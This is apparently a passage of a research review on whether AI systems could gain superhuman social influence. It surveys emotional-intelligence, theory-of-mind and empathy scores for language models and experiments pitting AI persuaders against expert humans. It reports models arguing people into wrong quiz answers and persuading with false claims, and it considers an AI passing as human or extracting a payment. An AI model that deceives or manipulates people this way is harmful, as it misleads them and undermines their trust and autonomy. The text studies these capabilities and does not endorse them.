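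Some of the clearest exceptions are people with unusual patterns of development. Some autistic people have very high IQs but find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling. Most people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have an intellectual disability, yet they are often talkative, expressive and eager to meet strangers. High general intelligence therefore does not guarantee social understanding, and people can be charming without being highly intelligent.

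Williams syndrome and autism each involve more than an excess or a lack of social skill. People with Williams syndrome often trust strangers too readily and struggle to keep friends, and their friendliness does not make them good at manipulating people. Autistic people's social difficulties may also come partly from a mismatch with non-autistic people, who often misread them too.

Some autistic people use deliberate reasoning to work out what others seem to know without trying. This can be slow and exhausting in a live conversation. But a fast machine could do a lot of this reasoning between messages, so general intelligence might partly make up for a lack of social intuition.

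### Beyond the human range

Weak correlations among people do not show that a superintelligent AI would lack influence, because studying only humans is range restriction on a much larger scale. By the correction formula, a correlation of 0.27 among people could rise to 0.94 across a range of intelligence ten times as wide.

Brain size, for example, correlates only weakly with IQ among people. Yet a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and no chimpanzee can learn algebra. Other differences between the two species also matter, but someone who had studied only humans might wrongly conclude that brain size hardly matters to intelligence.

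The figure of 0.94 does not show that a superintelligent AI would be very influential either, because it is based on the assumption that the relation remains a straight line far outside the range anyone has measured. Someone who knows 20,000 English words can hold a conversation much more easily than someone who knows 500, but knowing 200,000 would add very little, because the listener would not understand most of the extra words. Influence could level off in the same way, and if Simonton is right about leaders who do not simplify, it could even fall.

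Suppose an AI were 30 standard deviations above the average person in intelligence, although IQ tests have no meaning at that level. If leadership continued to rise by 0.27 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intelligence, the AI would be about 8 standard deviations above average in leadership, far beyond any human leader. If the gains stopped at an IQ of 145, it would be only 0.8 standard deviations above average, and about one person in five would be a better leader.

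Studies of people can hardly distinguish between these possibilities. A random sample of 10,000 people would include only about 13 with an IQ above 145, and they would vary so much in confidence, looks and background that their average social influence would be very uncertain. Testing far more people would give a better estimate for IQs of 150 or 160, but would not show what happens at much higher levels of intelligence.

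The correlations among people also reflect human personalities, which are hard to change, whereas a company can train an AI model to be warm, blunt or talkative. If extraversion helps people lead and ambition helps them sell, developers might make an AI more influential by training it to act extraverted and ambitious, without making it more intelligent. They might also do this by accident while trying to make the model more pleasant to use.

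## How language models score on emotional intelligence, theory of mind and empathy

A model trained to sound warm may not understand people. To measure this understanding, researchers have given language models tests that psychologists use on people, which involve judging what someone in a story feels, believes or should do next. They have also asked people to rate the empathy in the models' replies. Models usually do well on both, but it is less clear how well the scores predict their success with real people.

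### Emotional intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

One question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving the place where Alfonso works, and asks whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The test's designers based the right answers on appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion comes from a particular way of judging a situation. The theory points to relief, because something unpleasant has ended. The other tests use different answer keys:

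| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | The emotion that a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that a character feels | Known signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
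| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: regulation | Two thoughts they would have in an upsetting situation at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: management | How to deal with an upset colleague or client | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

The last test requires more than being nice. In one question, a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. The five possible responses represent five styles of handling conflict, such as giving way, compromising and avoiding the problem. Each style is correct in four of the 20 questions, so someone who always gave way would score 20%.

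The people in the comparison were mostly students, not therapists or salespeople. Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults online, who averaged 62%. All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the original human average, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two above it. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above average, so the models' scores are excellent but not superhuman.

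A test of this kind could hardly reveal superhuman understanding, because its answer key is based on expert judgment or a theory. A model that understood people better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

The models may also have seen some of the questions during training, since the full question lists for three of the tests are available online. However, they beat people by 18 to 26 percentage points on those three tests and by 30 points on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright. Copyrighted text can still end up in training data, but the larger lead on the regulation test makes it less likely that the models simply remembered the published questions.

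Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, after showing it the original questions and the right answers to any it had missed. Overall, the new versions were about as difficult for people as the originals, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). Raters found no close match among the originals for 88% of the new scenarios. Such tests would be hard to produce from memory alone.

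The results are only weak evidence that better reasoning improves scores. o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, beat ChatGPT-4 on four of the five tests. On the other, about dealing with upset colleagues and clients, it scored 74% to ChatGPT-4's 82%, a difference of fewer than two questions.

### Theory of mind

Theory-of-mind tests often check whether a model can keep track of beliefs that differ from the facts. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Second-order versions ask what one character thinks another believes.

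*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed the original version of a theory of mind test, but that models sometimes failed when researchers reworded or changed the story. Some of these failures may have little to do with social understanding. For example, a story might involve a transparent bag, which a model trained only on text has never seen.

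Schlegel and colleagues cite Michal Kosinski's finding that newer models did better than older ones on false-belief tasks. Kosinski concluded that theory of mind might improve as a by-product of better language skills. If so, developers could make a model better at understanding people without trying to.

Harder tests produced much lower scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a method that searches for stories that are difficult for models. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance on them. Because the stories were selected for difficulty, these scores are lower than the models would get on ordinary questions. But further training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so a high score may also reflect practice on one kind of puzzle.

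*Agentic Large Language Models* covers another test, in which models playing characters put their thoughts into words before speaking. Even strong models did worse than people, particularly at understanding false beliefs.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. The results were very uneven, and some abilities remained weak. An overall score can therefore be misleading, because a manipulator needs only the abilities its plan depends on. GPT-5.1 was outdated by late 2026, so the best current models may have overcome some of these weaknesses.

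In most of these tests, the story contains all the information the model needs. In a real conversation, a persuader often has to find out what the other person knows and wants, which o3 failed to do in the policy game.

### How empathic AI replies seem

Empathy ratings measure how empathetic a model's words seem to readers. In a 2023 study, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions that patients had posted on an online forum. Clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic but only 4.6% of the physicians', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of such studies. The clinicians, who did not know who had written each answer, preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations.

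Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, note that ChatGPT's answers were also longer and that doctors often have little time. They therefore compared GPT-4 with people who had more reason to do well. For their first experiment, they selected members of the public who had written compassionate replies. GPT-4's replies scored 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the people's scored 3.50.

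In a later experiment, 247 people judged replies by GPT-4 and by volunteers from a Toronto crisis helpline. GPT-4 again averaged 4.08, against 3.47 for the volunteers. When participants did not know who had written the replies, they preferred GPT-4's 74% of the time.

But the helpline trains its volunteers to talk to callers by phone, not to write a single message about an imaginary situation. People also rated the volunteers' replies as no more compassionate than those of the selected members of the public. The task may therefore have made little use of what the volunteers had learned. A single written reply also gives a good listener no chance to ask a question and adjust to the answer.

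The AI advantage in written replies is nevertheless consistent. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The paper's own study found a similar difference. Three models' replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support averaged about 4.2 for empathy, compared with 3.7 for replies by people with a background in psychology.

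Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models do well because they have learned a popular formula. A typical AI reply restates the person's problem, says their feelings are understandable, and then gives advice or information. A detailed version of this formula matched 83–90% of the models' replies in the first study and 60–83% in a second study with newer models. A simpler version matched about 90% of the AI replies in the first study but only 61% of the human ones. Models almost never asked questions or mentioned a similar experience of their own, whereas 68% of Reddit users' replies in the second study mentioned a similar experience.

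A model can follow this formula without understanding much about the person it is answering. That may be enough to make a good first impression, but someone who received the same kind of reply every evening for six months might begin to find it hollow, and ratings of single replies cannot show this.

People also distinguish between kinds of empathy. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate advice for someone whose relationship might be ending. GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice for recognising the person's feelings (4.08 against 3.56 out of 5) and for wanting to help (4.23 against 3.92), but not for seeming to share their feelings.

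Even a large lead in empathy ratings might not give a model much influence, since the chatbots in *Sensed but Not Told* could change people's trust and empathy but did not reliably change their donations.

### The effect of an AI label

People usually find the same reply less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. In nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies about their own emotional situations. Those who thought the reply came from a human found it more empathic and supportive than those who thought it came from an AI, but less so if they suspected that the human had used AI.

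*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in one of these studies, people felt 0.34 standard deviations less empathy from a reply when they thought an AI had written it. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who thought a human had replied felt more empathy than the average person who thought an AI had. Zhao repeated the study with 272 people and found a drop of 0.47 standard deviations.

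*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled as coming from AI, and the drop was almost identical when the label credited a human working with AI. An AI that speaks through a human assistant might therefore still seem less empathic if the listener knows that AI is involved.

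Festor and colleagues found much less evidence of a penalty. Labels had no significant effect in their first experiment, though the threshold for significance was stricter than usual. The averages moved in the expected direction, with the quality rating for AI-written advice falling from 4.13 under a human label to 3.91 under an AI label. People may care less about the source when judging advice for someone else than when they want comfort themselves, although Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a clear penalty among people judging replies to others. GPT-4's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when participants knew who had written each reply.

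These figures suggest that the quality of AI replies at least roughly makes up for the lower ratings they get when labelled as AI. Their average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations is larger than the drops of 0.27 to 0.47, though the studies used different people and tasks. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people felt equally understood by humans and AI when both were labelled accurately.

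People may still prefer to turn to a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three studies in which participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, then chose whether to read a reply by a human or an AI. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies they chose higher than the human ones.

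In one study, AI replies led human replies in empathy ratings by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies. The lead was only 0.18 in a later study, where the human replies came from crisis volunteers and selected members of the public. The people and situations also differed between the studies, but better human writers probably explain some of the drop.

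The preference for humans is modest, but it could matter for an AI that can comfort people only if they choose to talk to it rather than to a friend.

### Whether the scores predict success with people

Psychologists have some evidence that emotional intelligence tests predict how people behave. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about emotions and how to manage them seemed warmer and more competent during conflicts at work. But people usually gain this knowledge partly by dealing with others, so a good score is also a sign of practice. A model can learn the same answers from books, so it might handle a real argument worse than a person with the same score.

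The tests could also underestimate how well a model would do compared with people. Schlegel and colleagues point out that people often fail to use what they know about emotions because they are tired, in a bad mood or distracted by other demands. A manager who chooses the right response on a test may still shout at an employee after a bad day, whereas a model does not get tired or lose its temper.

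Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether raising a model's theory-of-mind score makes it better to talk to. They used techniques that improved the scores of GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on existing tests. Some techniques changed the instructions, for example by telling the model to consider what the other person could perceive. Others trained the model further on theory-of-mind problems.

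None of the techniques reliably improved results in simulated conversations about tasks such as mathematics, coding and editing. But they slightly improved GPT-4o's emotional support, raising its overall rating on one set of conversations from 7.37 to as much as 7.58. Llama's results were more mixed, and extra training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct.

The researchers then asked 100 people to choose a problem that mattered to them, such as academic pressure or a crisis at work, and discuss it over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked replies from the original model and its modified versions without knowing which was which, and the conversation continued from their favourite. The original GPT-4o averaged a rank of 2.53, and the modified versions averaged between 2.43 and 2.56, where lower is better. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, as were those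 for Llama.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the models may already have understood people well enough for most of these conversations, so any further improvement was too small to notice. The techniques may also have taught the models to solve puzzles about characters in stories, which doesn't help them much in understanding a worried student.

The study is good evidence that a model can score higher on a test without becoming noticeably better company. It is much weaker evidence about whether high-scoring models are more socially skilled than low-scoring ones, because it only compared slightly different versions of two old models. A better test would compare many models with widely differing scores. To measure influence, it would also need to record whether people did what the model tried to get them to do.

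## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

Unlike empathy ratings and tests of emotional intelligence, controlled experiments can record whether people do what a persuader wants. Until 2025, such experiments did not show AI to be clearly more persuasive than people. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments and found AI and human communicators about equally persuasive overall. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only language models. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

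The seven studies' results varied considerably, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and some of the models were as old as GPT-3. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI did better in conversations, but they estimated the effects of several factors from only 12 results, which can easily produce patterns that aren't real. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, July 2026) used an AI system to repeat the analysis. AI came out ahead by 0.14 standard deviations, though one of the eight studies included measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them.

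The human persuaders in these comparisons were often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that earlier research on political messages used human versions written by untrained online workers, whose writing can be poor.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave the humans a reason to try harder. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer that the researchers had told them to argue for. That answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. The other groups scored as follows:

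| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid members of the public | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered people's accuracy about twice as much as the human persuaders did. But its lead over them shrank from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth, mainly because people became less willing to believe its wrong answers. The human persuaders' success did not change during the quiz. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders. The humans had money at stake but wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

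### Five groups of human persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June and revised in November, tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering ones after seeing the results.

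The first three experiments measured attitudes. Listeners rated their agreement with one of ten statements about UK policy, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and rated their agreement again. Conversations could last up to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade mainly by providing information.

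AI had an effect of about 12.9 percentage points when the researchers combined the three experiments. The human groups did worse, however much they had prepared:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 13 conversations in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
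| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same 56 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople came from a separate tournament in which 1,154 members of the public competed over four rounds. Roughly the top 10% went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy statements, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

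Of these groups, perhaps only the selected laypeople were experts at this exact task, since they were chosen for doing it well. Debaters learn to impress judges. Canvassers learn to talk to people rather than type to them, which may be why they did no better than the selected laypeople. But each group had a different kind of skill, and AI beat them all by at least 4 points.

An average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person was a coached debater at 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in those experiments. No one had more than a few dozen conversations, so the researchers pulled extreme scores towards the group's average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's. If everyone had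 been as persuasive as AI, about 16 estimates would have been significantly higher by chance.

People within the same group also differed surprisingly little. The standard deviation of their persuasive effects was only about 0.7 points, and the researchers detected no differences in skill among the uncoached debaters. Even someone three standard deviations better than their peers would beat the group's average by only about 2 points, so Clinton's gifts might not have helped much here. Either persuasive talent varies less than people think, or a short text chat gives people little chance to use it.

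AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who began with a low opinion of the policy (8.7 points) than among those who already rated it highly (3.7 points). AI has therefore achieved superhuman persuasion in short text conversations with strangers, at least compared with all the human persuaders the researchers recruited.

### Coaching the debaters

Go players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a chance to do the same. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their own conversations to see how much each listener's views had changed. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations.

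Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Yet their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.5-point fall to a 2.5-point rise. AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The first figure is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment.)

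The debaters might have improved more with months of practice instead of eight hours, but much of what they had seen the AI do was impossible to copy. In the first experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

### Slowing the AI down

The most informative test removed this advantage in throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text. In the second experiment, one group of listeners talked to an AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages as short as the debaters'.

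Language models don't keep to word limits reliably, so the researchers adjusted the limit each day. If the debaters' average was E, and the model had averaged M words over a share p of the planned conversations, the next target was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

For example, suppose the goal was 51 words and the model had averaged 61 halfway through. The target for the rest would be (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The AI ended up averaging 55 words.

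At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The same models were 4.2 points more persuasive without the limits than with them.

The test changed the length of the messages and the delay together, so it cannot show which mattered more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that length may be enough. In one experiment, members of the public and GPT-5 tried to persuade people to accept assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. The researchers delayed GPT-5's messages so that it and the humans each sent one about every 30 seconds, but GPT-5's were roughly four times as long. In the first conversation, when the listener initially disagreed, GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time and the humans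 50%. GPT-5 probably also had more relevant knowledge than the human persuaders, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The tie with the debaters suggests that the AI had some skill beyond typing quickly, since even at human speed it matched champion debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them and studied their opponent. The limits may also have hurt it because its instructions were to persuade with information, a strategy that suits long messages. An AI with instructions designed for short messages might have done better.

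To pass for a person in a chat, an AI would have to write at a believable speed, and listeners rated the slower AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI pretending to be human might therefore have to give up its lead over a skilled human.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput matters because it lets an AI fit more facts into a conversation. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Listeners who talked with the slower AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well their partner understood them fell by only about half as much. This suggests that the limits reduced the AI's ability to inform more than its ability to build rapport.

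The number of claims also predicted how persuasive each group was, among both humans and AI systems. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no significant difference. The number of claims was a better predictor than the number of words, so padding a message with pleasantries probably would not have the same effect.

Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case. Listeners might take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Someone unsure about raising the minimum wage may care only about small shops, and a persuader who makes 37 points is more likely to mention small shops than one who makes four.

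This last possibility changes the account of persuasion as prediction plus search. A persuader who can make only one argument has to predict which one will work, but an AI that can present dozens can let the listener find the best one, so it doesn't need to understand the listener nearly as well. That would help explain how o3 could outperform human persuaders in the policy game despite being so poor at finding out what its target knew and wanted.

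The evidence for claim density is not conclusive, however, because the researchers compared groups that differed in many ways and did not run an experiment that changed only the number of claims. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. The debaters must have made claims that were more persuasive on average, or persuaded people partly by other means.

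Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States. They told each model simply to persuade in some conversations and to persuade with information in others. The second instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. In the first of their two experiments, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who agreed with it by 17.1 percentage points with the simple instruction and by 12.7 with the other. Telling a model to use information is not quite the same as getting it to make more claims, but the result shows that relying on information does not make every model more persuasive.

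Another explanation for AI's lead, that it sounds more certain, fits the evidence less well. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was part of why Claude did well, because it used words such as "completely" and "totally" at a higher rate than people did. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still outperformed them.

The evidence counts against the other possible explanation, that the humans lost because they tried to compete on facts, where AI is strongest. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI led them by 6.0 points.

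### How little accuracy mattered

In the policy conversations, false claims were linked about as strongly as true ones to attitude change and to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Truth made more difference in the quizzes. People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it, but chose the wrong answer only 46% of the time when Claude argued for that. Part of this gap exists because many people already knew the right answer. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in their final round by always having the persuader disagree with the listener. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The gap looks smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between the two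 gaps could be due to chance.

A quiz question about probability contains most of the information needed to answer it, so someone who thinks it through may notice that an argument is false. But nothing in the conversation shows that a statistic about hospital waiting times is false. Policy arguments depend heavily on such facts, which may be why listeners were so bad at noticing errors.

This affects how dangerous a persuasive AI could be, because a system that could persuade only with true claims would have little power to make people believe false ones. But these results don't show that lying has no downside for a persuader. The conversations were short, and listeners had little chance to catch a false claim and hold it against the speaker later. Listeners who do get that chance may come to trust the speaker less, as happened with the people who became more sceptical of Claude over ten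 quiz questions.

### Asking for money

The fourth experiment asked people for money, because moving a slider on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

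Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more. Listeners rated Claude higher on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to helping people plan how to give, though they may have given high marks for everything to whoever had convinced them.

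This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people gave up real money, but they could lose no more than £1, which they had only just received. When AppcoUK raised money for the charity in the ordinary way, it collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Persuading someone to give £36 of their savings may take a kind of trust that persuading them to give up a £1 bonus does not. The canvassers also worked in an unfamiliar medium, without the voice and face they normally use.

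### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners back. Of those from the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effects had changed as follows:

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect at the follow-up (pp) | 95% confidence interval at the follow-up |
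|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The gap between them had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. When the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude did not donate detectably more.

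It is surprising that any effect remained after ten months, since a typical listener had spent only 14 minutes on the subject. Its persistence also makes it unlikely that people had simply been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But an average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is small. It would be of little use to an AI that needed someone to hold a new belief for a year, unless further conversations could renew or build on the effect, which the researchers did not test. The fading matters less if the AI needs only one decision, such as a signature or a payment, because it can get that before the effect wears off.

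### Who was missing from the experiments

The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. People who would have refused, or closed the window after the first message, might have reacted differently. AI depends on the reader's patience more than a human persuader does, because its replies are so long. People may be less willing to read 294 words about immigration during a lunch break than when they are paid to stay.

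Chen and colleagues also found AI more persuasive than campaign videos, though the chatbots had more time to make their case. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that states charge their own residents, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video by 13.5. The video lasted at most a minute, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words. A campaign can show its video to people who are waiting for something else to start, but people have to choose to talk to a chatbot. This is one reason results from real campaigns and sales can differ greatly from those in the laboratory.

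The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much everyday persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and their patients. The experiments didn't include experienced salespeople either. A good salesperson might spend the first ten minutes learning about a customer and make the sale a week later, but that method would have little chance to work in a 14-minute chat.

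The chat software also limited the human persuaders in smaller ways. It blocked copying and pasting, to stop them from using AI-written text, and it did not let them start typing until their partner had replied. If pasting had been allowed, a canvasser with a file of prepared answers could have sent a 300-word message in seconds. That would have been a useful extra test, because it would have given humans much of the AI's speed without its ability to write something new for each listener.

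People can also speak much faster than they can type, and speaking might help them show warmth and confidence. But the researchers cite evidence that political videos are only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and that adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations does not make them more persuasive. So it is far from certain that talking would let humans catch up, especially as an AI could talk too.

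### Speed, knowledge and intelligence

These experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade expert humans in one setting, but much weaker evidence that intelligence is the reason. Kobi Hackenburg, who led the research, says in the Falling Walls interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that AI persuades through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation". The tie at human speed supports this. If the models had won by understanding people far better than the debaters did, they should have kept some of their lead even in short messages.

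Speed alone would not have been enough, since a search engine can return thousands of facts in a second without persuading anyone. To answer a listener who worries that a new tax will hurt pensioners, the AI must understand the worry, recall relevant facts and arrange them into a coherent reply. Doing this in under a second, on any of ten issues, takes considerable intellectual ability. Psychologists usually count broad knowledge and quick thinking as parts of human intelligence, and von Hippel's research found that quick thinkers seem more charismatic to their friends.

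The models' general abilities therefore seem to have helped them persuade, but this does not imply that they had a special insight into human weakness. Their advantage seems to come more from broad knowledge and instant recall than from the manipulative skill of a seducer or cult leader.

Reading speed limits this kind of advantage. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so one of the AI's 294-word replies already takes more than a minute to read. Writing a thousand times faster would not make a model more persuasive, because the reader could not keep up. Any large improvement in the same 14 minutes would have to come from choosing better words, and the experiments do not show how much a more intelligent model could improve that way.

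## Whether more capable models are better persuaders and negotiators

Researchers can test how much greater intelligence helps a model persuade or negotiate by giving different models the same task. They have mostly compared models of different sizes, because size is fairly easy to measure and larger models do better at many tasks. But size is only a rough stand-in for general intelligence, and some newer experiments compare the leading companies' models directly.

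### Single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on ten US political issues. The 25,982 participants gave their opinions after reading a model's message, a human researcher's message, or nothing. According to Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, the smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion.

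A message from an average-sized model moved people by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but the gains were logarithmic, with each doubling in size adding about 0.9 points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 2 billion therefore helps as much as going from 150 billion to 300 billion.

Even this law may overestimate how persuasive the largest models are. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. The law predicts that a model ten times larger would gain 2.9 points, but Bocconi University reports that under the best-fitting curve in the published version, a tenfold increase from 300 billion parameters would add less than 1 point.

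Larger models seem to have done better mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models with low scores persuaded nobody, and after the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer made a significant difference. The length of a message and its use of emotional or moral language did not reliably predict how persuasive it was. The two largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further in this way.

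These results count against the idea that every gain in general ability makes a model's writing more persuasive. But a short message leaves little room for skill. No model significantly outperformed the human researchers, and perhaps nobody can persuade a stranger much better in 200 words. A persuader can do more in a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

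### Scale in conversation

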